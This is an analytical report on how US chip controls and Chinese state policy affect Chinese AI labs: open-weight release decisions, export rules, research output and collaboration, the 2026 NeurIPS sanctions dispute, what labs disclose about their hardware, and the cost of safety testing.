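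Commercial interests explain the difference well. Keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private lets Alibaba require customers to use its own cloud. If it published them, Tencent and ByteDance could offer the same model. Moonshot is short of chips, so it gains more when other companies host its models. Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, well before the reported meetings.

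Politics may still have played a part. Alibaba attended the meetings and Reuters did not name Moonshot as a participant, so officials may have put more pressure on the larger company. A firm that already prefers to keep its best model closed would have little reason to resist. The evidence for a political motive would be much stronger if Alibaba stopped publishing its smaller Qwen models, or if Moonshot withheld the weights of its next model while still short of chips.

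### What China would lose by closing its models

Open weights have given Chinese labs users they could not have reached otherwise. A foreign company can adapt Kimi and run it on its own servers, without trusting a service in China with its data. As more developers build on Chinese models, Chinese labs gain influence over the field's tools and technical habits.

A lab can't take back weights it has published. Foreign competitors and armed forces can use them and remove safeguards. The government now treats the best models as a strategic asset, which makes free distribution harder to defend. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised a compromise that a group of Chinese legal experts proposed in May 2026. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or in China.

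On open releases, the October draft is more permissive than that. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that it reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access and operations abroad.

That preference is hard to reconcile with the chip shortage. If foreigners can use a model only through its developer's service, the developer has to supply the computing power for every answer. An open release lets foreign companies run the model on their own chips, which is more valuable to the developer now that new US rules limit renting computing power abroad.

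The Chinese draft may also affect labs that rent foreign-owned servers. Researchers at major labs have asked for guidance on whether it covers training or running a model on such servers, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The draft makes licences easier to get for data centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad, but many labs rent instead. If officials count using rented servers as an export, a lab could need a US licence for the chips and a Chinese one for the model.

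Zhipu could face a similar problem because the foreign governments it wants as customers may insist on running its models on their own servers. That would require a licence if the model is closed and above the thresholds. An open release would normally qualify for an automatic licence, so the controls could give some labs a new reason to release their models openly.

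## What is known about the effects on research

By most public measures, Chinese AI research has grown since the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, and much of it remains open. Good evidence shows that US measures against researchers have reduced scientific exchange between the two countries. No study has yet shown that Chinese state secrecy has reduced what researchers publish, partly because the reported travel limits and the draft export rules are recent.

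It is easy to misjudge why a Chinese lab has changed what it publishes. For example, if a lab's new technical report no longer names the chips it used for training, officials may have asked the lab to leave them out. The lab may also want to hide its costs from competitors, or worry that naming the chips will bring US sanctions. Or it may have lost access to Nvidia's chips and prefer not to advertise the weaker ones it uses instead. That loss could result from US export controls or from the Chinese government, which held back H200s that the US had licensed.

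In the table, "supported" means that consistent data or a study with a comparison group backs the claim. "Suggestive" means that something else could explain the evidence. "Unsupported" means that evidence is missing or contradicts the claim.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| More of China's AI graduates stay in China | supported |
| US measures against researchers have reduced exchange with China | supported for science as a whole, suggestive for AI |
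| Chinese AI researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers | unsupported |
| Chip controls pushed Chinese research towards efficiency and open models | suggestive |
| Chinese labs disclose less about their chips than they used to | suggestive |
| Chinese state secrecy has reduced publication | unsupported |
| The chip shortage has reduced safety testing | unsupported |

### Papers and citations

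Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has the broadest figures. It includes the number of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers that had authors in each country. A paper with authors in more than one country counts for each of them.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

China produced 17.8 per cent of all AI publications in 2024, compared with 7.3 per cent for the United States. But the database behind these figures had no country for 39.3 per cent of papers. If those papers are divided among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share is about 29 per cent (17.8 ÷ 60.7).

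China's rise after 2022 might have been faster without the chip controls, so it doesn't prove that they left research unharmed. About 80 per cent of Chinese AI papers come from universities and government institutions, and much academic work needs few chips. The figures also cover only English-language publications and end in 2024, before the first reports of travel limits.

Paper counts omit research that labs keep secret. A lab that withholds its best method and publishes three minor ones still adds three papers to China's total.

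Companies everywhere have become more secretive. They contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Of the 95 notable models in the index for 2025, 80 were released without training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. A Chinese company that published less would be following this international trend, and could do so without an order from Beijing.

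Conference figures are more recent. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had more authors on the accepted papers than any other institution, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. At another global AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32 per cent (The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026)). If state secrecy is keeping Chinese papers from being published, the effect is too small to see in these totals.

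### Who moves and who works together

Most Chinese AI researchers established in the United States have stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, worked at US institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, a similar share of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates, about 90 per cent, have stayed. Even a few departures can matter, since the ten who moved to China included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot.

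The sample leaves out younger people who never came to the United States. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, find that rising US-China tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15 per cent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Their result covers all the sciences, so the effect in AI may differ.

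Nearly 70 per cent of NeurIPS researchers who took their first degrees in China were still in the country in 2025, according to figures from *The Economist* in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The share was 37 per cent in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 data. Some of the recent graduates may still leave. According to the China AI Atlas, a website that tracks researchers' careers, many of the newer researchers in its data are not yet at the stage of deciding where to settle. Its 2025 cohort has 1,480 people, compared with 164 in its 2015 cohort.

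It is harder to establish why more Chinese AI researchers stay in China. US visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists discouraged some, but Chinese labs and universities also became much better places to do AI research. The AI Index reports that 89 per cent fewer AI researchers now move to the United States than in 2017. That figure can't explain why Chinese researchers stay, because the index's data on people exclude everyone in China.

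Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on collaboration. They studied the China Initiative, a US government programme from 2018 that made joint research with China harder to arrange and fund. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before it began with those who had worked with Europeans. Both groups were subject to the same Chinese policies, so Chinese secrecy is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The programme reduced the first group's citations by 6 per cent a year, and by more for very productive researchers in fields where the United States was dominant.

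That study also covers science in general. Some of the lost citations may reflect lost contacts, since researchers with fewer American co-authors may have fewer American readers.

The evidence for AI alone is weaker. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, found that 141 of the 2025 papers involved collaboration between US and Chinese labs, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Both years came long after tensions began, so the figures can't show how much collaboration had already disappeared. Still, 106 of the Chinese papers in 2025 featured Llama, the open-weight model from the US company Meta, so American models remained part of Chinese research.

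An older analysis of more than five million papers, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, suggests that both countries' AI research loses impact when their scientists stop working together. But the strongest researchers may find foreign partners most easily, so collaboration may explain only part of the joint papers' impact.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

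In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a US-based non-profit, wrote that US law left them "unable to accept or publish submissions" from sanctioned institutions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists Huawei, SMIC, China Telecom and the drone maker DJI among the Chinese companies affected.

The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS, an AI conference. Some senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, a government-affiliated body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

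WIRED reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* that CAST also stopped paying for Chinese scholars to travel to NeurIPS, and announced that it would no longer count papers from the 2026 conference as achievements when assessing research funding applications.

The organisers soon apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, explaining that the conference handbook had linked to a US government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). The new link leads to a US Treasury page that lists sanctioned people and companies, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The organisers say the corrected policy matches their practice in earlier years.

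A Chinese researcher who had previously helped run NeurIPS's paper selection told The Wire China in April that many colleagues had still decided not to submit (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). They feared that a NeurIPS paper would count as "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

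US sanctions law started this dispute, and CAST, a Chinese state-affiliated body, may have prolonged it after the organisers corrected their mistake. CAST's decision is the best-documented case of Chinese authorities discouraging AI researchers from publishing somewhere, although it redirects papers to other conferences rather than keeping them secret. It is unclear whether CAST has since reversed the decision. The boycott was not complete, because the organising committee still includes people from Peking University and Ant Group.

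NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December. If the Chinese share of papers has fallen there but not at the other large AI conferences of 2026, the dispute is the likely reason.

### Research after the chip controls

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to examine what developers did around four US policy dates, including the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. A developer who wants to build on someone else's project makes a copy, called a fork.

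Around those dates, the average language-model project gained 0.143 extra forks a week, or about one every seven weeks, from developers the study counts as Chinese, but only 0.012 a week from those it counts as American. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software to rule out a general rise in activity.

They locate developers crudely, assigning every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and New York's morning. Other events may also have affected the results. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after 2 December 2024, the last of the four dates, and that alone could have led Chinese developers to copy more AI code.

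Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers on efficiency, relative to the United States, after the 2022 controls. These papers cover methods such as compressing models or running them on small devices. The comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of each country's research.

China's lead in efficiency papers can grow even if its researchers' interests don't change. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers a year, a tenth of them on efficiency. If China's total doubles and the American total stays the same, China's lead in efficiency papers grows from zero to 100. The study also counts a paper once for each author, so large Chinese teams would raise the Chinese figure further. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and these changes, which is all their evidence supports.

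Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarce chips "likely" led to DeepSeek's memory-saving methods and encouraged Chinese labs to share their work. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper acknowledges that the designs of the best closed models are not public, which rules out a proper comparison with American labs.

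Nobody seems to have published a count of the chips named in Chinese papers, which would show more directly how research has adapted. Such a count would miss any papers in which labs don't name their chips.

### What the labs disclose

The technical reports and announcements of three Chinese developers show no common trend in what they reveal about training hardware.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
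|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: Nvidia H800, 2.788 million chip-hours | V4: chips for the main training run not stated |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash: 30 days of training, chipmaker not named | LongCat-2.0: over 50,000 Chinese chips, chipmaker not named |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image: Huawei Ascend | GLM-5: no claim to have used Ascend |

DeepSeek became less open about its chips. Meituan disclosed more about its second model than its first, and it gave the amount of training data for both. Zhipu's image model is the only one for which it named its chips, and naming them there made good publicity. Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, says Zhipu has since trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips.

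Although DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train V4, it described the model's attention method and communication software in detail. A lab that had become secretive in general would probably have withheld those details too, so the omission more likely has to do with the chips themselves. US officials are investigating how Chinese labs obtain Nvidia chips, while Chinese officials want labs to use domestic ones. A lab that trained on Nvidia hardware therefore has reason not to tell either government, and the V4 report can't show which government's reaction DeepSeek was concerned about.

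In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the US government often placed Chinese organisations under trade restrictions after they announced powerful new supercomputers. Chinese owners then released less information about their systems, and in 2022 they stopped submitting them to the Top500, a public ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) identifies the US restrictions as the likely cause, and suggests that owners using smuggled chips had another reason to withhold information.

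The same study's database has consistently covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance, which shows how little outsiders can measure. The number of Chinese systems added to it fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024, but with so much missing, these changes may reflect what owners announced more than what they built.

There is little evidence that the Chinese state has restricted research papers themselves. The draft export rules of October 2026 would exempt technology that academic papers have already made public. Researchers who cannot travel can still publish, but the reported travel limits could reduce the informal conversations in which researchers often learn of failed experiments and promising questions. Comparing how often staff from the affected labs presented their papers in person before and after May 2026 would show whether the limits have had an effect.

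### Safety testing

Chinese labs argue that a chip shortage harms safety because it leaves them less compute for testing and evaluation. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let the labs have more chips. Critics answer that the labs gave safety a low priority anyway, and Graylin's impression supports the critics.

The cost of a basic test counts against the labs' argument. Suppose a developer checks the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example by having it write a million answers of 10,000 tokens each:

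- tokens: 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰
- operations: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹
- share of the compute used for training: 2 × 10²¹ ÷ (6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.03 per cent

A lab with enough compute to train the model can also run this test. Other safety work needs far more compute, such as training several versions of a model to compare safety methods, or letting agents work for days to see whether they misbehave. A lab that is turning away customers for lack of chips might well cut that work. Engineers who spend their time adapting models to domestic chips also have less time for safety work.

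American developers with far more compute than Chinese ones often report no more safety results, so having plenty of chips evidently does not lead a company to publish them. The AI Index's chapter on responsible AI lists which of nine safety-related benchmarks developers had reported for seven well-known models. They had reported none for DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 4.1, and more than two only for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI cautions that developers also run internal tests, so the table measures what they disclose, not how much they test.

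Chinese academic work on safety appears to be growing despite the shortage. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* relays AI Index counts of papers on "responsible AI" at selected conferences:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 788 | 394 |

One year of data is too little to support CIW's conclusion that this is a structural shift. American research on the subject probably didn't halve in a year, so part of the change may come from which papers the index counted. The category also includes work on bias and governance, and university papers don't show what companies test before releasing a model.

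Some Chinese lab leaders have begun to stress safety evaluation publicly, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, according to Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing. Their statements don't show how many people or chips their companies assign to it.

The labs could settle the argument by publishing how much compute and staff time each spent on safety tests before and after its chip supply changed, but no Chinese lab is known to do so. The H200 deliveries of August 2026 were one such change. The labs' claim would gain support if ByteDance and Tencent then expanded their safety testing more than labs that received no chips, while the critics would have the better case if the two companies used all the new chips to train larger models. The US rule on renting chips abroad allows the opposite test, since some labs will lose compute in 2027 and others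 will not.
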